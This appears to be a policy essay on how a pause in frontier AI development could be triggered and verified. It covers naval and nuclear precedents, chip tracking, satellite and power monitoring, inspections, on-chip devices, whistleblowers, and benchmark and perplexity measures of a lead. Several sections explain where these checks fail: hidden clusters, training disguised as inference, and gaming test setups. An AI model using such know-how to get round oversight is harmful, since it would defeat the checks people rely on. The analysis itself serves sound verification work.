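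The notice period did not persuade Japan to change course. *The Times* had seen only "a bare possibility" that events during the three months' "breathing space" would make larger ships unnecessary, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL EXPANSION*. Japan had already refused to answer, and the treaty offered it no reward for stopping.

Article 25 also had no provision for restoring the limits. A party could exceed them for the rest of the treaty's term, which ran until the end of 1942, even if the outsider scrapped its oversized ship. By contrast, a party at war could suspend its obligations, but once the fighting stopped, the parties had to consult on a date for restoring them. Britain used this wartime clause on September 3, 1939, the day it declared war on Germany, according to a note from the U.S. State Department (1939).

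### Nuclear tests as a trigger

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a half-built ship. Underground tests shake the earth, and seismometers in other countries can record them without the tester's permission. Very small explosions are harder to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes and mining blasts.

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on August 6, 1985. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first set the moratorium to end on January 1, 1986, and offered to continue it if the United States also stopped testing. He extended it several times even though the Americans kept testing. In December 1986, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States held that test on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26.

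The moratorium began without requiring the Americans to do anything, and ended when an event occurred that both sides could observe. Its short terms let Gorbachev renew the offer repeatedly without promising to stop indefinitely. But they didn't change American policy, and an observable trigger does little good if the rival doesn't want to avoid setting it off.

During the moratorium, private scientists also showed that checking could start before governments had agreed on a ban. Under a 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists set up stations in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site. The project later placed stations near the American site in Nevada. The stations could gather evidence about how well the local rock carried the signals of small explosions, which was central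 to the dispute over whether anyone could verify a test ban. The seismologists did not work for the Soviet military, but they needed permission from the Soviet authorities to set up their instruments in Kazakhstan.

In 1992, Congress passed a ban on nuclear tests that depended on whether other countries tested. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Soviet Union and France had already begun moratoria, and many members of Congress wanted an American one. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment stopped tests until July 1993 and set conditions for resuming them. It also prohibited underground tests after September 30, 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", which would end the prohibition. This wording is still in the current text, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*.

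The default rule was clear, since the prohibition remained in force until a foreign state tested. But the trigger was very broad, because it treated a test by any state the same as a test by Russia. India tested in May 1998, less than 20 months after the prohibition took effect, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes that several foreign states have tested since 1996.

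Under the law's wording, India's test lifted the whole prohibition at once. The law required no notice or consultation and had no means of restoring the prohibition if foreign testing stopped. Yet the United States did not respond to the 1998 tests with its own. The clause only made testing lawful again, and the government still had to decide whether it was wise.

| | Gun limit, 1936 | Escalator clause, 1936 | US testing law, 1992 |
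|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A signatory of the 1922 treaty does not accept the limit by the deadline | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Any foreign state tests |
| Main evidence | The state's own reply | Reports about secret shipbuilding | Seismic signals |
| If there is no evidence | The limit rises | Not specified; in 1938 two parties counted refusal as confirmation | The prohibition stays |
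| Who decides | Nobody needs to | Each party for itself | Nobody named |
| Notice | The deadline is in the treaty | Three months, with reasons and consultation | None |
| Size of the response | From 14 to 16 inches | As much as the party thinks necessary, unless they agree on less | The whole prohibition ends |
| Way back | None | None | None |

### What carries over to AI

Notice, stated reasons and a limited response could work in an AI clause, but the timing would have to change. A battleship took about four years to build, so three months' notice was about a sixteenth of the time needed to respond. For an AI model developed in six months, the same fraction is about 11 days. Three months' notice would probably protect a pause better against hasty decisions, but it could give a cheating rival time to finish its model.

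Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to give notice faster and at lower cost. A developer that finds a dangerous capability could tell its rivals directly, announce it publicly, or tell a third party that passes on the warning. They also cite earlier advice that developers plan for pauses by preparing other uses for their computers and not promising particular release dates. A company that has done this loses less when it stops, so it has less reason to dispute the trigger.

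Silence is weaker evidence about an AI company than it was about Japan, because AI companies routinely keep secrets from competitors. Suppose an adjudicator initially thinks there is an even chance that a rival is training in breach of a pause, and that a cheating rival would refuse to answer 95 percent of the time. If an honest rival would refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to about 90 percent. If an honest rival would refuse 60 percent of the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises it only to about 61 percent.

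An adjudicator can make a refusal to answer more informative by giving honest companies less reason to refuse. Britain offered to keep Japan's figures out of print, and an AI company could similarly give its training records to an assessor who reports only whether it kept to the limit. Giving the rival something in return, such as the same information about the developer asking the question, would also help.

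The nuclear trigger carries over less well to AI, because a training run is easier to hide than an explosion. Anthropic distinguishes detecting a training run from the higher standard of verifying that a developer has stopped, and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Part of the reason is that the inputs to AI, unlike a gun with a 16-inch barrel, are general-purpose. The same computers can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

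Size is also a less reliable measure of danger for AI than for warships. A navy that kept to 35,000 tons had to give up some armour, speed or guns. An AI developer that keeps to a limit on computing power can still improve its methods, and may eventually build a model as dangerous as the one the limit was meant to prevent. A clause based on computing power would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would give the developer a chance to weaken it.

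### Choosing an adjudicator

Each party to the naval treaty judged for itself whether Article 25 applied. The same was true under the previous treaty, of 1930, when American officials did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" in a decision to keep more submarines, according to a statement published by the U.S. State Department. States rarely accept any other judge of their own security. Companies are more used to outside auditors, regulators and courts, so an AI clause can improve on the treaties by naming an outside judge.

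In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that no body had the standing to call a joint pause. A company can still appoint an assessor for its own promise. It could let the assessor determine the facts and keep the decision on how to respond, within limits set in advance. Hull's telegram shows why this division is useful. He thought the evidence for the trigger was incomplete, but he also had to decide what the navy needed, and that decision seems to have determined whether he treated the trigger as met. An assessor with no stake in the answer would have had to report that the evidence was incomplete. Britain and the United States could then have acted openly on Japan's refusal, if the treaty had listed refusal as a trigger.

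An AI developer could put these features together in a clause like this:

1. "We will start no training run above the stated size before July 1, 2027."
2. "If two independent sources on our list report that a named competitor has started one, the assessor will question that competitor in confidence and allow ten days for a reply. We remain bound in the meantime."
3. "If the assessor finds that the competitor has started such a run, we may train up to the same size, after publishing our reasons and waiting another ten days."
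4. "If the competitor refuses to answer, we may exceed the limit by no more than a quarter."
5. "The original limit binds us again for new runs once the assessor confirms that the competitor has stopped."

With the alarm rates used above and monthly checks, two sources would both report a cheating competitor 64 percent of the time in any one month. Over a three-month training run, the chance that both would report it in at least one month is about 95 percent, if each month's results are independent. With five honest competitors, there is a 14 percent chance that the assessor would needlessly question at least one of them over the same period. An honest competitor that answered would lose some time, but the pause would continue.

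The fourth rule is the most open to abuse, because a competitor that never made a promise has no duty to answer, and the developer may hope it won't. Limiting the response to a quarter reduces the damage if the competitor was honest but secretive. If it was cheating on a large scale, a quarter may be far too little, just as 45,000 tons was too little against the *Yamato*. The developer would then need better evidence before it could do more.

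## Checking whether a rival has stopped training

An assessor can apply a clause about a rival's training only with evidence that the rival does not fully control. Most proposals look for that evidence in the rival's computers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early scheme with three parts:

1. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector can collect later.
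2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Someone monitors the chip supply chain, so that nobody can gather a large number of untracked chips.

Shavit designed the scheme to leave consumer computers alone and to keep developers' models and data private.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes counting chips rather than tracking electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. The paper points out that inspectors must check both that a developer's declarations about its chips are true and that they leave nothing out. A cheat will try to get past whichever check is weaker. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, a developer able to build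 one faces a 30 percent risk of being caught.

### How large a forbidden run would be

Suppose a pause forbids training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though in practice a training run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in about 145 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about four years.

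The power and cooling figures in the next table come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), except the power figures for 100,000 and 1,000 chips, which are scaled from the paper's other figures.

| H100-class chips | Time for the run | Power needed | Cooling equipment | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 100 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes |
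| 10,000 | 4 years | 10 megawatts | The same, on a smaller scale | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Seldom |
| 100 | 400 years | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

Real frontier runs are similar in size. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. He compares cheating on this scale to stealing the Louvre's "entire Renaissance collection" rather than just the Mona Lisa.

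Inspectors only need to find any group of chips large enough to finish a forbidden training run before the pause ends. That means about 80,000 H100s for a six-month pause but only about 20,000 for a two-year pause, so a longer pause needs more sensitive detection.

### Seven kinds of evidence

None of the methods below can fully verify today that a rival has stopped training. The judgements about how ready each method is rest mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Koopmanschap and Barten.

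| Evidence | What it can show | Secrets it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership records | How many chips a developer has | The size of its fleet | Exists, with gaps; a worldwide registry is only proposed |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | Few | Exists |
| Declarations and inspections | Whether the declared chips are where they should be | Sites and equipment | Familiar from nuclear agreements; proposed for AI |
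| Records of computation | What a declared cluster computed | Weights, data and code, unless protected | Research stage |
| Devices on chips or networks | The same, with less reliance on the developer's word | The same | Some chip features and a pilot exist; secure versions do not |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Whatever staff reveal | Could start soon; effect unknown |
| State intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Potentially anything | Exists |

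### Sales and ownership records

New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes new chips as considerably easier to track than those already sold. Tracking new chips would become harder if production spread to many more factories.

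For chips already sold, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, if anyone could gather the chips and run them unnoticed.

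Tax records may close some of the gap. Fithian points out that a business with $10 million of new computers has a strong reason to report them, because it would otherwise lose large tax savings. Tax records are less useful when a government is hiding the chips itself.

Even a perfect register of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that many Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government responded by requiring data centres to get an American licence before renting more than a set amount to Chinese clients. Sales records can also give the wrong location for chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed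 International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. A register used to verify a pause would have to list rental contracts, and inspectors would have to check regularly where the chips are.

### Satellite images and power use

Data centres get hot, and their cooling equipment is often visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

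Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites. Sites may also be harder to find when their owners try to hide them, which the owners in the sample did not. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out that someone could do it.

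Electricity records can narrow the search, because AI data centres use large amounts of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them, some as large as 500 megawatts. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, few enough for inspectors to examine one by one. But there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smaller ones.

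Both methods can show that a data centre is off, because it then uses hardly any power and gives off hardly any heat. Neither shows whether computers that are running are training a model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders could therefore check a complete shutdown far more easily than a pause like OpenAI's in September, which apparently left its existing products running.

### Declarations and inspections

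Under most proposals, developers first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then count the chips and look for discrepancies. Baker and colleagues consider lists of data centres less sensitive than descriptions of the work done there, which would include model weights and algorithms. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

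Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to visit a suspected site. A 2025 report on verification by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford includes both, along with tamper-proof cameras, inspections of chip factories and a register of chip locations.

A developer that agrees to inspections and then turns an inspector away has broken its promise, regardless of what the inspector would have found. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements treat such a refusal as a sign of a serious violation. For unclear cases, they suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating the site, then demanding more intrusive checks, and finally requiring the developer to switch off the cluster for a while.

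An inspector walking through a data centre can confirm that 20,000 chips are there but can't see what they are doing. Verifying a declaration that all of them are answering customers' questions requires a different kind of check.

### Confirming what a cluster computed

The basic method is to repeat part of the work. Suppose a developer declares that a cluster spent March training a small, permitted model. The developer keeps copies of the weights from different points in the run, together with the data and code it used between them. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, reruns the training from the earlier one and checks whether the result is close to the later one. If it is, the developer probably did the work it declared.

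The snapshots in Shavit's scheme connect these records to real chips. If a developer secretly uses a tenth of its chips for forbidden training, an inspector who takes snapshots from 30 randomly chosen chips has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer uses only one chip in a hundred, the inspector needs about 300 snapshots for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the chips save accurate snapshots and that the inspector can recognise the forbidden model.

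The developer's records must also account for all the work the cluster could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating this total from the chips' power use. If the estimate can be wrong by 5 percent, a developer with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which would take about eight years to finish the training run in the example. A developer with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000, which would finish it in about 290 days. The accounting therefore has to be more precise the larger the fleet a developer may legally operate during a pause.

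Records like these contain a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose repeating the calculations on a small cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster could take in a great deal of data but release only a short answer, such as "complies" or "does not comply".

The method is still at the research stage. A dishonest developer might invent data or code so that a false record passes the test, and researchers have no reliable way to catch this yet. Repeating the same calculation on AI chips can also give slightly different results, so inspectors have to distinguish harmless variation from a false record.

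### Devices on chips and networks

Security features in chips could help inspectors check how the chips are used. With secure boot, which some chips already have, a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could be written to log what the chip does. Confidential Computing lets two parties use each other's data without seeing it. Each party encrypts its data and gives access only to a program that both have examined, running on specified hardware. The chip runs the program and signs the result. An inspector could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

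Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that the method can work between willing parties. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could hack the current versions. They also worry that a country may not trust chip security features designed by its rival. Many older chips might have to be replaced.

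Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. Network taps would read the data that chips send each other and compare it with the declared work. They are well suited to detecting training, because thousands of chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including the Oxford report, would limit how fast chips can exchange data. Both sides would have to examine the taps for hidden functions, and the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips.

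Other devices would enforce a pause as well as check it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits inside a chip that stop working unless they regularly receive a new, digitally signed licence. One of its calculations assumes two licences a day for each part of the chip. During a pause, the issuer could withhold licences from a developer that refused inspection. The issuer could also shut down a hospital's AI system or another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action.

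### Staff and intelligence agencies

Of the sources on this list, only people can explain what a cluster is for. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but can't say how well these would work. Much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret training project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. If only 20 know, it is about 18 percent. AI systems already do much of the work at frontier companies, so the number of people a secret project needs is probably falling. Colleagues also influence each other, and in a company where everyone believes that rivals are cheating, the chance that anyone reports the project could be close to zero no matter how many people know.

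Interviews may reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts. They may also expose trade secrets, so a programme should limit the questions to whether the company has kept to the pause. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

State intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the rival's permission. They may have the best chance of finding a well-hidden data centre. But their evidence is hard to use in a joint pause, because a government that accuses a rival may have to reveal how it knows or ask everyone to trust its claim. A company's assessor usually has no access to this evidence.

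Baker and colleagues argue that six methods, three technical and three based on people, could each eventually provide evidence on every part of verification. But cameras, network taps and power meters can only monitor data centres that inspectors know about, so adding more devices at known sites will not help if a hidden one goes undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as forbidden training runs become smaller, detection of hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail.

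### What weakens the checks

Forbidden runs will need less compute as developers find more efficient ways to train. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithmic efficiency triples in a normal year. At that rate, after two years a cluster of 10,000 H100s could match the example run in about 160 days instead of four years. After four years, 1,000 H100s could do it in about 180 days, and satellites would seldom detect a cluster that small. A pause would probably slow this progress, but researchers can improve algorithms without training a frontier model.

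Some of that research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and later use the results in larger training runs approved by inspectors. One remedy would be to scan every prompt to an AI model and every response for signs of forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the scan would have to cover almost every cluster in the world that could run one. That would expose far more private information than counting chips does, and would hardly be worth it for a pause of a few months.

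Training is also becoming harder to tell apart from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks similar on the chips to working for a customer. The difference is that the developer then uses the results to change the weights. An inspector who sees only that a cluster spent 90 percent of its time running a model could be looking at a popular product or a large reinforcement learning run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse figures such as this share or the number of training operations would not be enough to catch covert development.

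A model's performance can improve without any change to its weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations can perform at frontier level if it tries each problem many times, reasons for longer or works through a program that breaks the task into steps. Because these methods count as use rather than training, a developer could keep a promise not to train and still end the pause with a more capable system than it had at the start.

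Some pauses are much harder to check than others. For the next year or two, a ban on very large pretraining runs looks fairly easy to check at known data centres, because such runs occupy so many chips for so long. Checking a ban on reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI and Anthropic partly paused in the summer of 2026, would require good records or monitoring devices, and checking a ban on research would require people willing to talk.

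### How quickly inspectors must find out

A check is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly keeps training from the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. It needs longer than six months because it can no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries.

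Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits two years before it cheats can catch up in less than six months. Inspectors who visit twice a year might therefore discover the violation only after the follower has caught up.

Faster detection costs more. In the model, an agreement can last only while neither country has to pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause:

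| Change to the example | How long both countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| They also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the exact months, which mean little. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So closely matched rivals, who most need a joint pause, also need better checks than a leader and a distant follower do.

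Gan applies the argument to Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters. The pause could last five years only with much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or a limit on new chips.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed such a limit. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. These would run approved models quickly but could not do some of the operations that training needs. Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody used them for forbidden training, and phase them out as the new ones arrived.

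*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, says a pause in AI development could last a decade or more. The most restrictive inference-only chips would have one approved model's weights built permanently into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them while a better model appears every few months. A long pause would remove that objection. Scientists could still use some training chips at internationally supervised sites, where they would have to declare their work.

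The proposal would ease the problem in Gan's model, because the number of chips available for secret training would fall during the pause instead of growing. It would also simplify inspections, because an inspector could check what kind of chip a data centre contained instead of working out what each chip had been doing.

The researchers studied only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. They assume that governments can control the few companies that supply chip factories and can find nearly all existing chips. Fithian says the tools for checking those chips are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

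Finding the existing chips may be the hardest technical step. If a census missed just 1 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, about 200,000 would remain outside the system, enough for two clusters of the size in the example. The researchers reply that cheating would take far more than owning the chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the English version of their article, estimates that a developer trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while convincing the world that it was using them for something else. This is a good answer for the first years of a pause, but the researchers acknowledge that it becomes weaker as training gets more efficient.

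They also admit that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists, and that leaders in Washington and Beijing may not have the patience for a long agreement. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks political will may be the hardest part.

*Beyond Training* doesn't discuss the proposal, but its argument implies another gap. Cheap, fast inference lets an existing model do more by trying more often or reasoning for longer. If inference-only chips were widespread, AI systems could therefore become considerably more capable during the pause, and could help design better training methods for use afterwards. Permanently fixed weights also have a safety drawback, because if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous fault, its developer could filter the questions and answers but couldn't retrain the copy in the chip.

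### American companies and the two governments

A pause among American companies would be much easier to check than one between the United States and China. Congress could give a regulator the power to enter data centres, demand records and protect whistleblowers. Some companies have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could report what they see. The companies buy many of their chips from the same suppliers, and their largest data centres are well known.

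A government could also choose a rule that needs little interpretation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. An auditor could compare the work customers paid for with the work the chips could have done, and ask about any difference. The auditor would still have to confirm that the customers were real and not training models of their own. The rule would also stop internal safety research, so it makes more sense for a few weeks than for a year, and the AI Futures Project itself treats it as a stopgap.

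An inspector checking compliance between the United States and China has to consider that a government may be helping the cheat. It can forbid flights over a suspected site, withhold electricity records and punish anyone who talks. Each side may also distrust the other's chips and monitoring devices. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Baker and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a company broke an agreement alone or with its government's support.

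A secret training run may be easier to notice in China because the country has fewer chips, so the run would use up a large share of its computing power. Fithian claims that the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI. China still has enough chips for a secret run. Epoch AI attributed at least 1.1 million chips to China, which is enough for 11 clusters like the one in the example if the chips are roughly as fast as H100s.

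Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, doubts that governments will pay for the necessary checks. He points out that nuclear inspections took decades to build and still have significant gaps, and that states are far less willing to accept the costs of verifying an AI agreement. IFP, an American think tank, more modestly recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, before either side has agreed to a pause. Joint tests of network taps or power meters would be a sensible start, since they could expose weaknesses before anyone's security depended on the results.

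If the two governments wanted to pause before such devices were ready, their most reliable option would be to switch off an agreed list of large clusters. Satellites and power meters could confirm the shutdown without access to any model weights. Customers would lose the services those clusters provide, and each side would still have to rely on its intelligence agencies to find any unlisted clusters.

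## Checking how close a rival is and how safe its work is

Satellite images and power records can show that a rival has switched off a cluster, but they reveal very little about how many months behind the rival is or how good its safeguards are. A lead clause depends on the size of the gap, which outsiders have to estimate from test scores. A matching clause depends on the safeguards, which they have to estimate from company documents and inspections.

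### From test scores to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 167 points, two more than the runner-up. Epoch AI has estimated that the top score has recently grown by 14 to 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, a two-point lead equals about 1.6 months of growth.

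Small revisions to the scores can greatly change a lead this small. Each point corresponds to about 0.8 months, and Epoch AI's figures differ slightly between editions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, so the gap is still two points. If Astra's score alone had fallen by one point, its lead would have halved without any change in either model.

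Anthropic's lead clause requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and a two-point gap is much too small to provide it. If each score has a standard error of one point (an invented figure) and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points (√2). Astra would be about 92 percent likely to be ahead, but only about 11 percent likely to be at least three months ahead. For 90 percent confidence in a three-month lead, the measured gap would have to be about 5.6 points, or four and a half months.

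Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI's new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. This should help an assessor, who could then use the probability that one model is ahead. That probability is closer to what a clause requires than the difference between two rounded scores.

The answer also depends on which abilities count. On Epoch AI's separate scale for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Anthropic defines a highly capable model by its effect on AI research, which involves much programming, so someone applying the lead clause could reasonably prefer this scale. If scores on both scales rise equally fast, OpenAI would be about 2.4 months behind on this scale instead of 1.6 months ahead.

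The ranking of companies can change within days. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A comparison of the companies' best released models on November 16 would have been out of date the next day. On another index, by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But in Anthropic's own results, Carbon led on a test of business tasks, by 53.9 to 51.4 percent.

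### What the scores leave out

Public tests mostly cover released models, and companies wait different lengths of time before releasing them. If one company keeps its best model private for four months and another for only one, comparing their products understates the first company's relative progress by three months, almost twice the gap between Astra and its closest rival. Anthropic, for example, finished training three models between July and October without releasing them.

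The released version may also be weaker than the one the company uses. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. An outsider who tests Fable on those subjects may be measuring its safeguards as much as its ability.

Tests also stop being informative as models approach a perfect score. If one model answers 97 percent of the questions and another 98 percent, the second could be slightly better or far better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks models had largely exhausted the existing benchmarks by the time GPT-4 arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

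On harder tests, a model's score depends heavily on the setup. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30 percent of the time. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts any success, the score rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. More time to reason and better tools can have a similar effect. A company can therefore make its lead look large by publishing its own model's score under the best setup, or avoid a duty to delay by finding a setup in which its rivals do well. A clause should specify the setup along with the test.

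Even a fair test may not measure the ability that matters. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So a company could lead on the index without being close to automating research, and in that case the lead clause would not yet apply to it.

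### Perplexity as a common measure

On November 22, OpenAI proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text or code, a measure that does not depend on a list of tasks (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki also published figures for OpenAI's models, which he acknowledges gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages these logarithms and changes the sign:

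log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to this number, here about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki links several log-perplexity scores to abilities that OpenAI observed in its models. The descriptions below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

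| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Models gain transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model begins to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
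| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities, though OpenAI does not know which |

Most pause proposals limit computing power, but those limits lose their effect as training becomes more efficient. A limit on perplexity has the advantage of applying to the resulting model, however its developer trained it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by Tenobrus of METR that makes this point. Tenobrus's colleague Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI, and hopes other companies will publish their models' perplexity.

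### Pachocki's reservations

Mint's *Explained* reports four difficulties that Pachocki himself lists. The most serious one for a lead clause is that companies differ in their training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The scores are hard to compare partly because they are averaged per token, and models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters of code, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 240 for each. If one model divides the code into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their scores are 0.80 and 0.96. On OpenAI's scale, the second would look weaker than GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead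 gives both models 0.24.

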